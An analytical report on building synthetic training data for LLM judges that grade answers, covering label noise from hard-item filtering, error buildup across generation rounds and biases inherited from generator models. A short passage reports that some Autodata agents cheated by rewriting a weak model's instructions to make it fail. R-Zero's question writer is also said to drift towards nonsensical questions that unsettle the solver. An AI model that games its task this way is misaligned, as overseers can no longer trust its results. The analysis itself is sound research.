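Such a generator could draw on the many variations in their list of false negatives, which has seven broad classes and 31 subcategories. These include an interval written as an inequality ((−∞, −5) and k < −5), a power written out (10³ and 1000), and values given with and without names ("16, 3, 1, 1" and "w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1"). Some pairs, such as 600/7 and 85.71 or 1.27% and 1.3%, are equivalent only under a lenient grading policy. In another pair, P(x) and p(x), capitalization makes no difference. But it matters in the genotype codes that Zhao and colleagues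 found among their judge's errors, so even a rule as simple as "ignore capitals" needs exceptions.

The synthetic answers also helped Xu and colleagues balance their data. They needed more correct examples because fewer than four in ten of the real responses that the checker had rejected were correct. From 638,000 real and synthetic items, they drew 159,000 for training, half labeled correct and half incorrect. But a dataset that is balanced overall can still be unbalanced within one kind of answer. If every unusual-looking formula in the training set is correct, the judge can learn to accept such formulas without working them out. Including incorrect formulas that look equally unusual would prevent this.

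### How much of the training data is synthetic

The shares vary a good deal. The table leaves out TinyV because Xu and colleagues don't count its real and synthetic items separately. For xVerify, the synthetic items are those added by changes of form.

| Training set | Synthetic items | All items | Synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier | 24,294 from templates and 18,118 formula variants | 96,832 | 43.8% |
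| CoSineVerifier, versions without tools | 10,000 | 73,714 | 13.6% |
| CoSineVerifier with tools, first stage | 1,523 | 8,523 | 17.9% |
| CoSineVerifier with tools, reinforcement learning | 9,456 | 9,456 | 100% |
| xVerify | 6,263 | 43,204 | 14.5% |

Liu and colleagues give the number of template items as 224,294 in one sentence. This must be a typo with an extra digit, because only 24,294 fits their total.

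The more important disagreement is over the number of "long-tail" items in CoSineVerifier, meaning those for the ten rarer categories. The main text gives 10,000, but the appendix lists 2,000, plus 8,000 "difficulty-oriented" items that o3 wrote from hard cases in any category. The team made the difficulty-oriented items in repeated rounds and kept those that the current judge got wrong. Both versions give a total of 10,000 synthetic items, so they differ only on what 8,000 of them were for.

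The appendix is probably right. Its figures add up exactly to the 73,714 items in the training set, and the first stage for the tool-using judge contained only 1,523 long-tail items. Feng and colleagues filtered that stage for correct verdicts and short outputs, so 1,523 could well be what remained of 2,000. An extra 10,000 items would have roughly doubled the number of cases in the rarer categories, while 2,000 would have increased it by only a fifth. If the figure is 2,000, Feng and colleagues tried to correct much less of the imbalance between categories than the main text suggests.

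### Failure modes and four kinds of item

Forge, a system described in September 2026, asks its generator for a set of contrasting items around each mistake, which none of these teams did. Yuan and Qian built it to improve the written instructions and training examples for models that answer questions, predict criminal charges or operate apps. They didn't apply it to judges, but its way of organising failures could be adapted to them fairly easily.

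Forge keeps a list of "failure modes", each with a short description of what went wrong and the failed runs that support it. A language model reads each new failure and assigns it to an existing mode, improves that mode's description, or creates a new mode. In one run, an agent had to follow every classical artist with at least 16 followers on a simulated Spotify. It followed five and missed a sixth because it looked only at the first page of results. Later, an agent that had to accept payment requests on a simulated Venmo accepted only two of ten, again because it looked only at the first page. Forge filed both failures under "incomplete paginated search", a description that mentions neither music nor payments.

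To write a new example, Forge gives its generator the description of the failure mode and one of the failed runs, including the model's steps and the feedback on them. CoSineVerifier's generator also receives one real case, but with a category name that describes the response. A failure mode for a judge would instead describe the judge's mistake, such as "treats two intervals as equal when their endpoint numbers match, without checking whether the endpoints belong". This gives the generator much more information about which cases would mislead the judge.

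Forge also gives each mode items in proportion to its failures, while Feng and colleagues used synthetic items to strengthen the rarest categories. Under Forge's rule, CoSineVerifier's eight cases of meaningless repetition would get about one item in 10,000. That seems too few to teach a judge anything, but the rule avoids basing hundreds of items on eight cases.

For each mode, the generator writes four types of item in turn:

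- A **positive** item changes the setting but requires the same correction as the original failure.
- A **negative** item looks similar, but the correction would be a mistake there.
- A **boundary** item changes one key condition, and the right behaviour changes with it.
- A **stress** item keeps the original difficulty and adds distractions or further constraints.

Yuan and Qian use all four types because a model trained only on positive items may apply the correction too widely. They illustrate the types with a question about which actor played Marty McFly in *Back to the Future* and co-hosted a particular Emmy ceremony. The model answered "Michael J. Fox", but the benchmark's reference answer was "Michael Andrew Fox". For the boundary item, they keep the actor and the clues but ask for his professional name, which makes "Michael J. Fox" the right answer.

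The same example shows how easily a defective seed can go unnoticed. As described, the original question asked which actor it was and didn't request his full name, so most people would accept "Michael J. Fox". The answer failed because the grader required an exact match. Forge is meant to raise the benchmark score, so it can reasonably teach a model to give the form the grader requires. But a judge trained on the original case labeled "incorrect" would learn to reject a right answer.

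The evidence for the four types comes from eight benchmarks, none of which tests judges. Revising the instructions alone gave an average score of 64.17%. Adding synthetic examples based on randomly chosen training examples lowered the average to 62.38%. Basing the synthetic examples on failure modes instead raised it to 68.24%, and also specifying the four types raised it to 72.18%.

Yuan and Qian also used Forge's examples to retrain judges, which changes the model itself. On three tasks, adding the examples to the original training data raised accuracy from 57% to 65%, from 69% to 73% and from 43% to 51%. Each test set had only 100 questions, and they trained only once on each set of data. They also didn't test the same number of untargeted examples, so the gains may have come from having more data rather than from the four types specifically.

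### The four types applied to an interval

Suppose the question is to solve x² ≤ 4 for real x, the reference answer is [−2, 2], and a judge wrongly accepts the response (−2, 2). Both 2 and −2 satisfy the inequality and the response leaves them out, so the right verdict is "incorrect". The four types could produce these items:

| Type | Question | Reference answer | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
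| Seed mistake | Solve x² ≤ 4 for real x. | [−2, 2] | (−2, 2) | incorrect |
| Positive | For which real t is t² − 2t ≤ 8? | [−2, 4] | −2 < t < 4 | incorrect |
| Negative | How long is the interval of real solutions of x² ≤ 4? | 4 | The solutions are (−2, 2), so the length is 4. | correct |
| Boundary | Give one interval of length 4 on which x² ≤ 4 always holds. | [−2, 2] | (−2, 2) | correct |
| Stress | Solve x² ≤ 4 for real x. | [−2, 2] | A long solution confirms that 2 and −2 both satisfy the inequality, then concludes (−2, 2). | incorrect |

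In the negative item, the response makes the same endpoint error in its reasoning but gives the right length, and the judge compares only final answers. In the stress item, the reasoning includes the correct facts about both endpoints but reaches the wrong conclusion, which a lenient judge may overlook.

The boundary item keeps both answers from the seed mistake and changes only the question. The new question asks for any interval of length 4 on which the inequality holds, so (−2, 2) is now correct. CompassVerifier's patterns conflict on this item. One rejects any interval whose endpoints differ from the reference answer, while another accepts a different expression if it meets all the stated conditions. A template based on the first pattern would mislabel this item.

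Changing the response tests a judge more than changing the question does. With the original question and reference answer, "−2 ≤ x ≤ 2" is correct despite the different notation, and [−2, 2) is incorrect because it leaves out one endpoint. A more obvious boundary item would change ≤ to < in the question. The solution of x² < 4 is (−2, 2), so the original response, (−2, 2), would now be correct. This would test a model that has to solve the problem, which is the situation Forge was designed for. But a judge also sees the reference answer, which would change to (−2, 2) as well, so it would only have to notice that the two answers are identical.

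The easy item, with x² < 4, is still worth keeping because round brackets are correct there. If every response with round brackets in the training set were incorrect, the judge could learn to reject round brackets and ignore the question. Developers who keep only the items that the current judge gets wrong would discard this item.

Most items in this set don't need declared labels. A program can choose any two numbers a < b and ask for the real solutions of x² − (a + b)x + ab ≤ 0, which are [a, b]. With a = −2, setting b = 2 gives the seed question and b = 4 gives the positive one. For any such pair, (a, b) is an incorrect answer to this question, b − a is the correct length of the solution interval, and (a, b) is an acceptable answer when a question asks for an interval of that length. A language model could reword the questions for variety. The stress item needs a language model to write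 a convincing solution, but the program can still specify the final answer and set the verdict.

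## Keeping only the items the judge gets wrong, and how that collects wrong labels

A judge already grades many generated items correctly and learns little from them, so Feng and colleagues discarded the items their judge got right and trained on the rest. But the only evidence that the judge got an item wrong is that its verdict differs from the generator's, and the generator's verdict may be the wrong one.

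### CoSineVerifier's loop

The procedure, which Feng and colleagues print as Algorithm 1, starts with a pool of hard cases and an empty training set. The generator is o3, and the judge is the tool-using version of CoSineVerifier after its first stage of training. Each round has four steps:

1. o3 writes new items, using the hard cases in the pool as examples.
2. The judge grades every new item. If its verdict differs from the one o3 attached, the item counts as a failure.
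3. The failures go into the training set.
4. The same failures also go into the pool, so o3 can imitate them in the next round.

After four rounds the training set had 9,456 items, about 2,400 per round, and the team used them for reinforcement learning. They don't report how many items o3 wrote in total. The algorithm doesn't retrain the judge between rounds, so later rounds differ from earlier ones only in the examples o3 sees. It also doesn't check o3's verdicts.

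### The same filter for reward models

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) apply a similar filter to reward models, which score responses instead of giving verdicts. Developers train these models on pairs of responses, labeled with the one people preferred. Their method, REFORM, looks for good responses that the reward model scores low and bad responses that it scores high.

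To find a good response with a low score, REFORM starts from a language model trained to write preferred responses. At each step, it takes that model's five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and picks one that lowers the score, with an extra term meant to keep the text fluent. To find a bad response with a high score, it uses a model trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the score. It keeps a new response only if the reward model ranks it and its partner from the original pair in the wrong order.

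An item's response must be clearly good or clearly bad, and its score must contradict that. REFORM tests the second condition on every item but mostly assumes the first, because a model trained to write good responses is supposed to produce them. Pathmanathan and Huang had two language models rate the responses when they evaluated the method, but they trained on the responses directly and mention further human labelling only as an option.

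In one of REFORM's published examples, the question asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank, and the preferred answer suggests glitter. The supposedly good variant of that answer is a garbled refusal that warns of a "bad rabbbiath". The reward model gave it −3.56, which counts as a mistake if only harmlessness matters, but many readers would say the score was about right.

Pathmanathan and Huang made variants for only 5% of the original pairs. Their published training sets are 10% larger than the originals, the increase that two variants per selected pair would give if the filter removed none. Either the search almost always succeeded or the published counts are from before filtering.

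### What the filter is for

The reason for discarding easy items is strongest in reinforcement learning. In CoSineVerifier's training algorithm, the judge grades each item eight times. If all eight verdicts are right, or all eight are wrong, none scores above the group's average and the judge learns nothing from the item, so the algorithm drops the group.

Items that a model always or never gets right can make up most of a dataset. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) reports that the model being trained had mixed results on only 12.2% of a large collection of mathematics problems. It never solved 6.3% and always solved the rest. Training on about 862 problems with mixed results also gave higher average accuracy than training on the sample of roughly 7,000 they came from. Choosing items by difficulty can therefore save a lot of computation, provided that the labels are right.

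### How the share of wrong labels grows

Let e be the share of generated items whose reference verdict is wrong, and let a be the judge's accuracy on those items. Assume for now that the judge's errors are independent of the generator's, and that the only verdicts are "correct" and "incorrect".

The loop keeps an item when the judge and the label disagree, which can happen in two ways. Either the label is wrong and the judge is right, with probability ea, or the label is right and the judge is wrong, with probability (1 − e)(1 − a). The share of kept items with wrong labels is therefore:

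ea / (ea + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The table applies this to 10,000 generated items, of which 5% have wrong labels.

| Judge's accuracy | Kept with a wrong label | Kept with a right label | Share of kept items with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| 90% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 95% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 98% | 490 | 190 | 72% |

A more accurate judge gets a training set with a larger share of wrong labels, mainly because it makes fewer real mistakes to collect. Between the top and bottom rows, the number of wrong labels rises only from 400 to 490, while the number of useful items falls from 1,900 to 190. The two numbers are equal when e = 1 − a, meaning the generator mislabels items as often as the judge misgrades them. Once the judge's error rate falls below the generator's, most of the judge's "failures" are correct verdicts.

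Feng and colleagues don't report either rate for their synthetic items, but their benchmark results allow a rough estimate. On VerifyBench-Hard, o3 misgrades about one case in nine, and the model they trained to become the tool-using judge was 84.1% accurate before that training. If both models performed the same on the synthetic items, about 40% of the 9,456 items kept would have wrong verdicts. If o3 mislabelled only 5% of its own items, the share would be about 22%. The finished judge scored 91.9% on the same benchmark, higher than o3, so the 40% figure looks too high, unless something in the training limited the effect of the wrong verdicts.

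### If the judge and the generator make the same mistakes

Independence is a convenient assumption, but language models often make the same mistakes, as Kohli found with nine of them. Let b be the share of all items on which the label and the judge's verdict are both wrong. With only two verdicts, they then agree, so the loop discards the item. The share of wrong labels among the kept items becomes:

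(e − b) / ((e − b) + (1 − a − b))

At a fixed judge accuracy, each shared error removes one wrong label and one genuine judge mistake from the kept set. The share of wrong labels therefore falls if they were the smaller group and rises if they were the larger. With e = 5% and a judge that is 80% accurate, b is 1% if the errors are independent, and raising it to 4% cuts the share from 17% to 6%. For a judge that is 98% accurate, raising b from 0.1% to 1.5% increases the share from 72% to 88%. At 95% accuracy, the share stays at 50% whatever the overlap. The formula leaves out that the judge never trains on the mistakes it shares with the labels.

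The filter also collects items that have no clearly right verdict. If a judge accepts a borderline response half the time, the filter keeps that item with 50% probability, compared with 10% for a clear item that the judge grades correctly 90% of the time.

The wrong labels that remain are also unlikely to be random. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random label flips from wrong labels that follow a model's own errors, and argue that this distinction explains why some studies find noisy training data harmless and others find it destructive. For example, if o3 always treated a missing unit as an error, the filter would keep these items whenever the judge correctly accepted the response. The judge would then train on many examples of one consistent wrong rule, which is much easier to learn than random errors.

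### Measurements of the effect

The best measurements come from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes, and people have checked the labels of its 50,000 validation images twice. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used these checks to measure how common wrong labels become when only the images that classifiers get wrong are kept. Wrong labels made up 11.1% of all the labels, 28% among the images that one older classifier got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong. Only 11% of those 1,892 images were the hard cases such a filter is meant to find, which are correctly labelled pictures of a single object.

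Guo's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much shared errors matter. The single classifier's filter kept about a quarter of the images, which works out at roughly 63% of the mislabelled ones and 20% of the rest. With 1,000 classes, a classifier whose errors were independent of the labelling errors would hardly ever pick the same wrong class as the label, so the filter should have kept nearly all the mislabelled images, and they would have made up about 38% of the kept set. The measured share was 28%, presumably because the classifier had learned from labels with similar mistakes. Even so, the filter more than doubled the share of wrong labels.

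*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) tests how training on collected failures affects a model that answers questions about images. An audit found wrong labels in 37 of 100 failures collected from the model. In a broader sample, chosen regardless of whether the model had failed, the auditor disagreed with 16.6% of the stored labels. Training on the failures without checking them reduced accuracy on a carefully labelled test from 87.4% to 80.8%. The model also began to fail on 17.6% of the question pairs it had previously answered correctly. Training on failures that had passed a check led to a score 11.6 points higher than training on unchecked ones. The two runs differed only in which failures they used, so that choice explains the gap.

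There is also some evidence from judges. *RankJudge* (2026) generates pairs of conversations, plants a flaw in one, and asks a judge to find it. Few of the labels were wrong, but wrong labels were most common among the hardest pairs. A judge trained on the easiest group of pairs scored more than twice as high as one trained on the hardest group. Part of that difference may come from difficulty alone, since a model can fail to learn from a very hard example even when its label is right.

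The filter also finds genuine failures, and none of this means that most persistent failures are bad labels. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed faulty and ambiguous questions from older benchmarks that many researchers regarded as solved, and leading models still made real mistakes on the remaining questions. A developer can't tell genuine failures from bad labels from disagreement alone.

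The share of wrong labels that generators produce varies a good deal. Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, audited 40 answers that Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, had written to train an adviser for students going abroad. Between 28% and 40% contained a factual error. Hosen also found four errors in the trained adviser's answers and traced each to the training data. The sample is small and the generator is old. A long answer about visas and scholarships also has many more chances for error than a single verdict, so 5% could still be realistic for a judge's items.

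### A wrong reference answer and a wrong verdict

Most of these measurements concern wrong answers to questions. Wrong answers do less harm to a judge than to a model that has to produce answers, because a judge learns from the verdict, which can still be right even when the answer is wrong, as in the earlier boiling point example.

Suppose an item asks how many moons Mars has and gives "3" as the reference answer, although Mars has two. If the response is "three" and the verdict is "correct", the judge still learns to match a word with a numeral. A model trained to answer questions would learn a false fact from the same item.

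Now suppose the reference answer is "2", the response is "two, Phobos and Deimos", and the verdict is "incorrect". Every fact in the item is true, but the judge learns to reject a correct response because it spells out the number and names the moons. The e in the formula counts this kind of mistake.

The hard-item filter can also favour false reference answers. Suppose an item asks how many moons Mars has and gives "3" as the reference answer. The judge may accept "2" because it is correct, despite instructions to follow the reference, so the loop counts a failure and keeps the item. Training on that item teaches the judge to defer to the reference answer. Developers generally want this from a judge that compares answers, but it probably makes the judge less likely to detect wrong reference answers in real benchmarks.

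### Which wrong verdicts affect the judge

Reinforcement learning automatically filters out some wrong labels. If the judge gives the right verdict on all eight attempts at a mislabelled item, every attempt contradicts the label and the algorithm drops the group. This happens 85% of the time if each attempt has a 98% chance of being right, but only 17% of the time if that chance is 80%. So the wrong labels that affect the judge are mostly on items where it was already unsure, and where it may be easiest to push towards the wrong verdict.

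CoSineVerifier's reward strengthens that push. Feng and colleagues give the judge 1 point for matching the reference verdict, add half a point if it also used a tool, and subtract half a point if it didn't match and used no tool. On a mislabelled item, a judge therefore earns 1.5 for running code and reaching the wrong verdict that matches the label, but −0.5 for giving the right verdict without a tool.

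*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found the same pattern in programming tasks, where automatic tests decide whether a fix is right. Most of the tasks that the model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes. These tasks had almost no effect on training, because every attempt earned the same reward. Filtering by success rate removed many of them but kept the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved, which do affect what it learns.

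Supervised training, where a model learns to copy the given labels, has no such protection. An example changes the model most when the model gives its label a low probability, so a wrong label that the judge confidently disagrees with has a large effect. Feng and colleagues trained the two tool-free versions of CoSineVerifier this way, on 8,000 difficulty-oriented items.

### When failures become examples

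The last step of CoSineVerifier's loop puts the failures back into the pool. If o3 receives a mislabelled item as an example of what the judge gets wrong, it may write more items with the same fault. The judge will correctly disagree with the labels on many of those items, so the loop will keep those items too.

Wrong labels could build up over successive rounds. Suppose the judge is 90% accurate, and o3 mislabels 5% of the items it writes from a correctly labelled example but 20% of those it writes from a mislabelled one. If the first round's examples are all correctly labelled and each later round uses only the failures from the round before, wrong labels make up 32% of the kept items in the first round, then 49%, 56% and 58% in the next three. The 20% is a guess, but even at this modest rate, most of the kept items are mislabelled by the third round.

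CoSineVerifier's pool also keeps its original cases, which dilutes the effect by an amount that depends on how many there were. Feng and colleagues don't give that number. If the pool started with all 63,374 disputed cases, synthetic failures would still make up only about a tenth of it in the fourth round, but if it started with a few hundred, synthetic failures would outnumber the originals after one round.

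Lee and colleagues avoided this in *LLM2LLM* by having the teacher model work only from original examples. They also wanted to limit the dataset's growth. If a share p of the examples fails in each round and the teacher writes one new example per failure, n original examples add np new ones per round. If the teacher also worked from synthetic examples, the dataset would grow by a factor of 1 + p each round, reaching n(1 + p)^j examples after j rounds.

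Their experiment supports the point about growth. Starting from 100 GSM8K problems, ten rounds produced 471 new examples when the teacher used only the originals and 4,302 when it also used its own output. Both totals are consistent with a failure rate just under one half. Training on the smaller set gave 23.75% accuracy, and training on the larger one gave 18.32%. On CaseHOLD, a set of legal questions, the accuracies were much closer, at 64.50% and 63.75% respectively.

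The evidence that errors spread is weaker. One GSM8K set is nine times the size of the other, and Lee and colleagues didn't count the wrong labels in either. They also suggest that the later examples may have drifted from the original kind of problem, which would lower accuracy even if every label were right.

*LLM2LLM* also differs from CoSineVerifier's loop in that it trained on every new example, including ones the student could already solve. It used failures only to choose the original examples. Because the new examples weren't filtered, their share of wrong labels stayed at e, though some computing time went to easy examples.

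Stronger evidence of decline over rounds comes from R-Zero, a system in which one copy of a model writes mathematics questions and another solves them. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds and had a stronger model check them. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. To measure the harm, they trained one model on 766 valid and 507 invalid questions, and another on the same set with the 507 repaired. Training with the invalid questions raised the average score across seven benchmarks only from 46.17 to 46.54, while training with the repaired ones raised it to 49.91.

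R-Zero rewards the question writer when the solver is uncertain, and a nonsensical question is an easy way to make it uncertain. In CoSineVerifier, o3 isn't retrained, so only its examples push it toward such questions. Label quality should decline more slowly there, but Feng and colleagues don't report it by round.

### Choosing items that are difficult but not too difficult

Keeping items of middling difficulty instead of the hardest ones can still favor invalid questions. R-Zero kept a question only if between 30% and 80% of the solver's attempts gave the most common answer. Li and colleagues found that in the fifth round this filter lowered the share of valid questions further, from 39.5% to 27.64%. A badly defined question can look moderately difficult because attempts at it also tend to give scattered answers.

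*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), a system from Meta, adds a second model to the test and looks for questions that a strong model can answer and a weak one can't. For questions about computer science papers, the strong model had to score at least 65% on average and the weak one under 50%, with a gap of at least 20 points. The generator usually started with questions that were too easy and needed 6.6 attempts on average to produce an acceptable one. Of the failed attempts, 80% were too easy for the weak model, and 13% were too hard for the strong one to answer reliably.

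Legal questions had the opposite problem. The weak model averaged 16% on the first versions and often scored zero on every attempt at a question, which gave it little to learn from. *Autodata* made these questions easier, raising the average to 28%. After training on them, the weak model scored 0.441 on a legal benchmark, compared with 0.377 after training on the same number of ordinary synthetic questions. Kulikov and colleagues conclude that training questions should be "just right" for the model, which sometimes means making them easier.

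For a judge, the same idea would mean keeping an item only if the current judge disagrees with the label and a stronger judge agrees with it. If 5% of labels were wrong, the current judge were 90% accurate, the stronger one were 95% accurate and their errors were independent, adding the stronger judge would cut the share of wrong labels among kept items from 32% to about 2%. But if the stronger judge repeated half of the generator's labelling errors, the share would be 20%. It could easily be higher still if o3 checked its own items.

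Kulikov and colleagues also found that some of their agents cheated. The agents were supposed to write questions that the weak model would fail, but some changed the weak model's instructions to tell it to be weak.

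## Biases the items take over from the model that writes them

Even when every label is defensible, synthetic items reflect which answers the generator treats as equal and what kinds of mistakes it writes. The judge learns these choices in the same way it learns facts about grading.

### Grading conventions

Developers of automatic judges follow different rules for issues such as missing units and rounding. The table compares the error patterns behind the synthetic items for Liu and colleagues' CompassVerifier with the grading prompt that Feng and colleagues gave CoSineVerifier.

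| Response | CompassVerifier's patterns | CoSineVerifier's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Right number, no unit | no rule for missing units, only for converting them | correct |
| Number that rounds differently | incorrect if it has more decimal places than the reference | correct if both agree to two decimal places |
| Equivalent but unsimplified | incorrect if the question asks for simplification | correct, with 96/33 for 32/11 as an example |
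| Text that breaks off | invalid | incorrect |
| Right option letter with unrelated option text | incorrect | correct if the letter clearly identifies the option |

The difference over truncated text rarely affects a benchmark score, because the response gets no credit under either verdict. The other differences can change the score. For example, if the right option is "B. Uranus" and the response is "B. Neptune", one set of rules rejects the response and the other arguably accepts it.

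Two rounding rules can each accept answers that the other rejects. Read literally, the two-decimal rule accepts 0.001 when the reference answer is 0.004, because both round to 0.00. One of the prompts Liu and colleagues print has a 1% tolerance instead, which rejects that response but accepts 1250.40 for 1250, which the two-decimal rule rejects. Two of their other prompts only require values to match when "rounded appropriately". If DeepSeek-V3 voted under all three rules, a response 0.5% off the reference answer could get a split vote just because the rules differed, and then reach the annotators as a difficult case.

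Feng and colleagues' materials are inconsistent about whether answers must be in simplest form. Their error category includes answers that aren't, but their grading prompt accepts 96/33 for 32/11. o3 wrote the items without that prompt, so it may well have marked equivalent fractions "Incorrect" in some of them. Training on those items would teach the judge to go against its instructions.

Users may find it hard to change a convention a judge has learned this way. Liu and colleagues trained CompassVerifier on many rewordings of its prompt to keep its verdicts the same. When they switched to the prompt from VerifyBench-Hard, the largest version's accuracy fell only from 89.7% to 86.8%. This stability is useful, but a judge trained to disregard wording might also disregard a new tolerance a user writes into the prompt.

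The largest version of CompassVerifier scored 90.8% on its makers' own benchmark, while GPT-4o scored 76.4%. Part of that lead may come from CompassVerifier's familiarity with its makers' conventions. When Feng and colleagues tested both models on VerifyBench-Hard, the gap was 4 points instead of 14. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks contain different questions and GPT-4o reasoned before its verdict only in the second test.

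The most direct remedy is to state the grading convention in each item and vary it. A response of 120.4 to a problem with a reference answer of 120 could be labeled "correct" under a stated 1% tolerance and "incorrect" under a rule requiring an exact match. The judge has to read the rule to get both right. Using several generators wouldn't help here, because generators with different conventions would produce contradictory labels.

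### Surface features that give away the verdict

Each of CompassVerifier's error patterns has a fixed verdict, so the roughly 715 items from an average template probably all have the same verdict.

One pattern rejects responses that have more decimal places than the reference answer and are rounded differently. If the real training data contain 300 responses with extra decimal places, of which 100 are wrong, adding 715 wrong ones raises the share of wrong responses in this group from 33% to 80%. Counting digits then predicts the verdict fairly well, and it is much easier than comparing the numbers. A judge that learns this shortcut will over-correct. For example, it may reject 3.1416 when the reference answer is 3.14.

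CompassVerifier's opposed patterns work against such shortcuts. For example, some accept a change of mind and others reject one, so the judge can't rely on the change of mind alone. CoSineVerifier's categories include only changes of mind that should be rejected.

A judge could also learn to use the generator's writing style as a shortcut. If most of o3's items for CoSineVerifier's rarer categories have the verdict "Incorrect", anything typical of o3's style helps to predict that verdict. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a student model, each on responses from a different generator, then trained BERT, a small language model, to tell the students' responses apart. BERT was right 82.4% of the time, when guessing would have given about 33%, so a model can learn such traces of style. The experiment did not test whether judges use them when grading.

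The remedy for both kinds of shortcut is to mix verdicts within each category, as Forge does with its negative and boundary items. The same generator should write the correct and incorrect responses, in the same format and at similar lengths. If o3 wrote only the incorrect ones and the correct ones came from real models, the category would be balanced, but the judge could still infer the verdict from o3's style.

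### Invented mistakes and real ones

Invented mistakes may be easier to find than real ones. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), using two sets of 48 flawed proofs for problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. People made one set by putting errors into correct solutions. The other came from TROJAN, a system in which Claude Opus 4.6 inserts the errors, criticises the result and revises it.

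Language-model judges graded both sets from 0 to 7, and their grades agreed better with the reference grades on the synthetic proofs. Quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones, was on average 0.07 higher for the synthetic set, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Thinking did worse on that set.

This is a small gap for 48 proofs. Chance could easily move a single judge's measure by 0.1, and averaging over many judges doesn't fix this because they all graded the same proofs. But the comparison may understate how much synthetic mistakes differ from real ones, because the people planted their errors deliberately too. Someone who really misunderstands a problem may take a completely different route from the official solution.

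Planted errors can also be easy to locate. Where a proof is supposed to earn full marks, TROJAN's generator may closely paraphrase the reference solution. A judge with the reference solution can then look for the passage that differs from it, without following the argument. The equivalent in a final-answer item would be a response that copies a long reference answer except for one bracket.

Search queries provide better evidence of a gap between generated and real text, though they are only an analogy for grading. *CASTLE* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared generated queries with those of Airbnb users. About 35% of the real queries had only one or two words, such as "cabin". Three simpler generation methods produced no queries that short. Wei and colleagues' method gave the generator a query from a user survey as a pattern for each new one, which raised the share to 3.9%. Using real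 search queries as patterns raised it to 8.1%.

A generator may tidy up model responses in a similar way. If prompted for a response that abandons a right answer, it might write two clear sentences, with the second withdrawing the first. In a real model's response, the same reversal could be hard to find among thousands of words.

Developers can avoid much of this bias by using real responses and changing them as little as possible, as with the truncated responses described earlier. They can also keep real items in every stage of training. Feng and colleagues used only items written by o3 in the reinforcement learning stage of their tool-using judge, although they could have mixed in some of their disputed real cases.

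### How often the judge expects a wrong answer

Oversampling a rare mistake trains a judge to recognise it, but also to predict it more often. In CoSineVerifier, disputed cases in the ten rarer categories made up under 1% of all real responses, but synthetic items for these categories made up 18% of the tool-using judge's first training set. The first figure leaves out easy cases on which all the models agreed, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the increase is probably still large.

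Since most of these categories call for rejection, the share of wrong responses probably rises too. This affects the judge most when it is unsure. Let t be the share of wrong responses in training and u the share in use. If wrong responses look the same in both settings, and right ones do too, a judge that has learned the training frequencies will estimate:

odds that a response is wrong = true odds × [t / (1 − t)] / [u / (1 − u)]

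With t = 70% and u = 40%, the odds are 3.5 times too high. A response with a 30% chance of being wrong appears to have a 60% chance, so the judge rejects it. For a clear case, the estimate might rise from 1% to about 3%, which doesn't change the verdict. The wrong verdicts therefore occur mostly in the borderline cases that synthetic items are meant to help with.

Ospanov and colleagues' results suggest that judges do learn such frequencies from synthetic errors. They trained two Qwen3.5 models on TROJAN's proofs and tested them with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. They report each judge's average error and its root-mean-square error, which combines the average error with the spread of errors around it. The spread follows from the formula spread² = (root-mean-square error)² − (average error)²:

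| Judge | Reference solution and marking scheme | Average error, before → after | Spread, before → after | Kappa, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | yes | +3.23 → +0.27 | 2.36 → 2.06 | 0.02 → 0.35 |
| 27B | yes | +1.54 → +0.77 | 2.55 → 1.95 | 0.36 → 0.47 |
| 9B | no | +0.63 → +0.39 | 2.44 → 2.37 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
| 27B | no | −3.40 → +0.21 | 2.33 → 2.49 | −0.11 → 0.06 |

Without the reference solution, the larger judge's grades were 3.4 points too low on average before training. Training almost removed this average error, but the spread of the judge's errors didn't shrink, and agreement stayed close to chance. The judge had apparently learned what grade a typical proof received, but very little about which proofs deserved higher grades. With the reference solution, the spread fell for both judges, so they also got better at grading individual proofs.

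This is the most direct evidence on the problem because these judges trained on deliberately inserted errors, although they graded proofs rather than final answers. Learning the typical grade helped on this test but could make a judge too strict with mostly correct proofs.

Balancing the verdicts in the training set reduces the problem, but no single balance suits every use. In one of Liu and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, for example, the trained model's score on MATH-500 rose from 34.1% to 83.3%, so the share of wrong responses fell from about 66% to 17%. If a judge gives a probability with its verdict, developers can grade a small sample of current responses by hand, estimate u, and divide out the extra factor.

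### Favouring related models

A judge trained on o3's items might grade responses more generously when they come from o3 or from models that learned from it. The main evidence is again by analogy, because it comes from judges that compare two open-ended responses.

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B write responses to 30,000 prompts, trained student models on the responses, and then used the same three models to judge the students against one another. Their "preference leakage score" measures how much better students do when the judge is the model that wrote their training data. For example, if a student wins 60% of comparisons according to that judge and 40% according to the other judge, the average is 50%, and the first figure is 10 points, or 20%, above it. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two students in a pair.

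For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the generator and judge were related:

| Relation between generator and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect wasn't universal, as the score was close to zero with GPT-4o and Llama as the same-model pair. CoSineVerifier's relation to o3 is also the reverse of the one in the second row, because its judge trained on the generator's output. Li and colleagues include this case in their definition but didn't test it.

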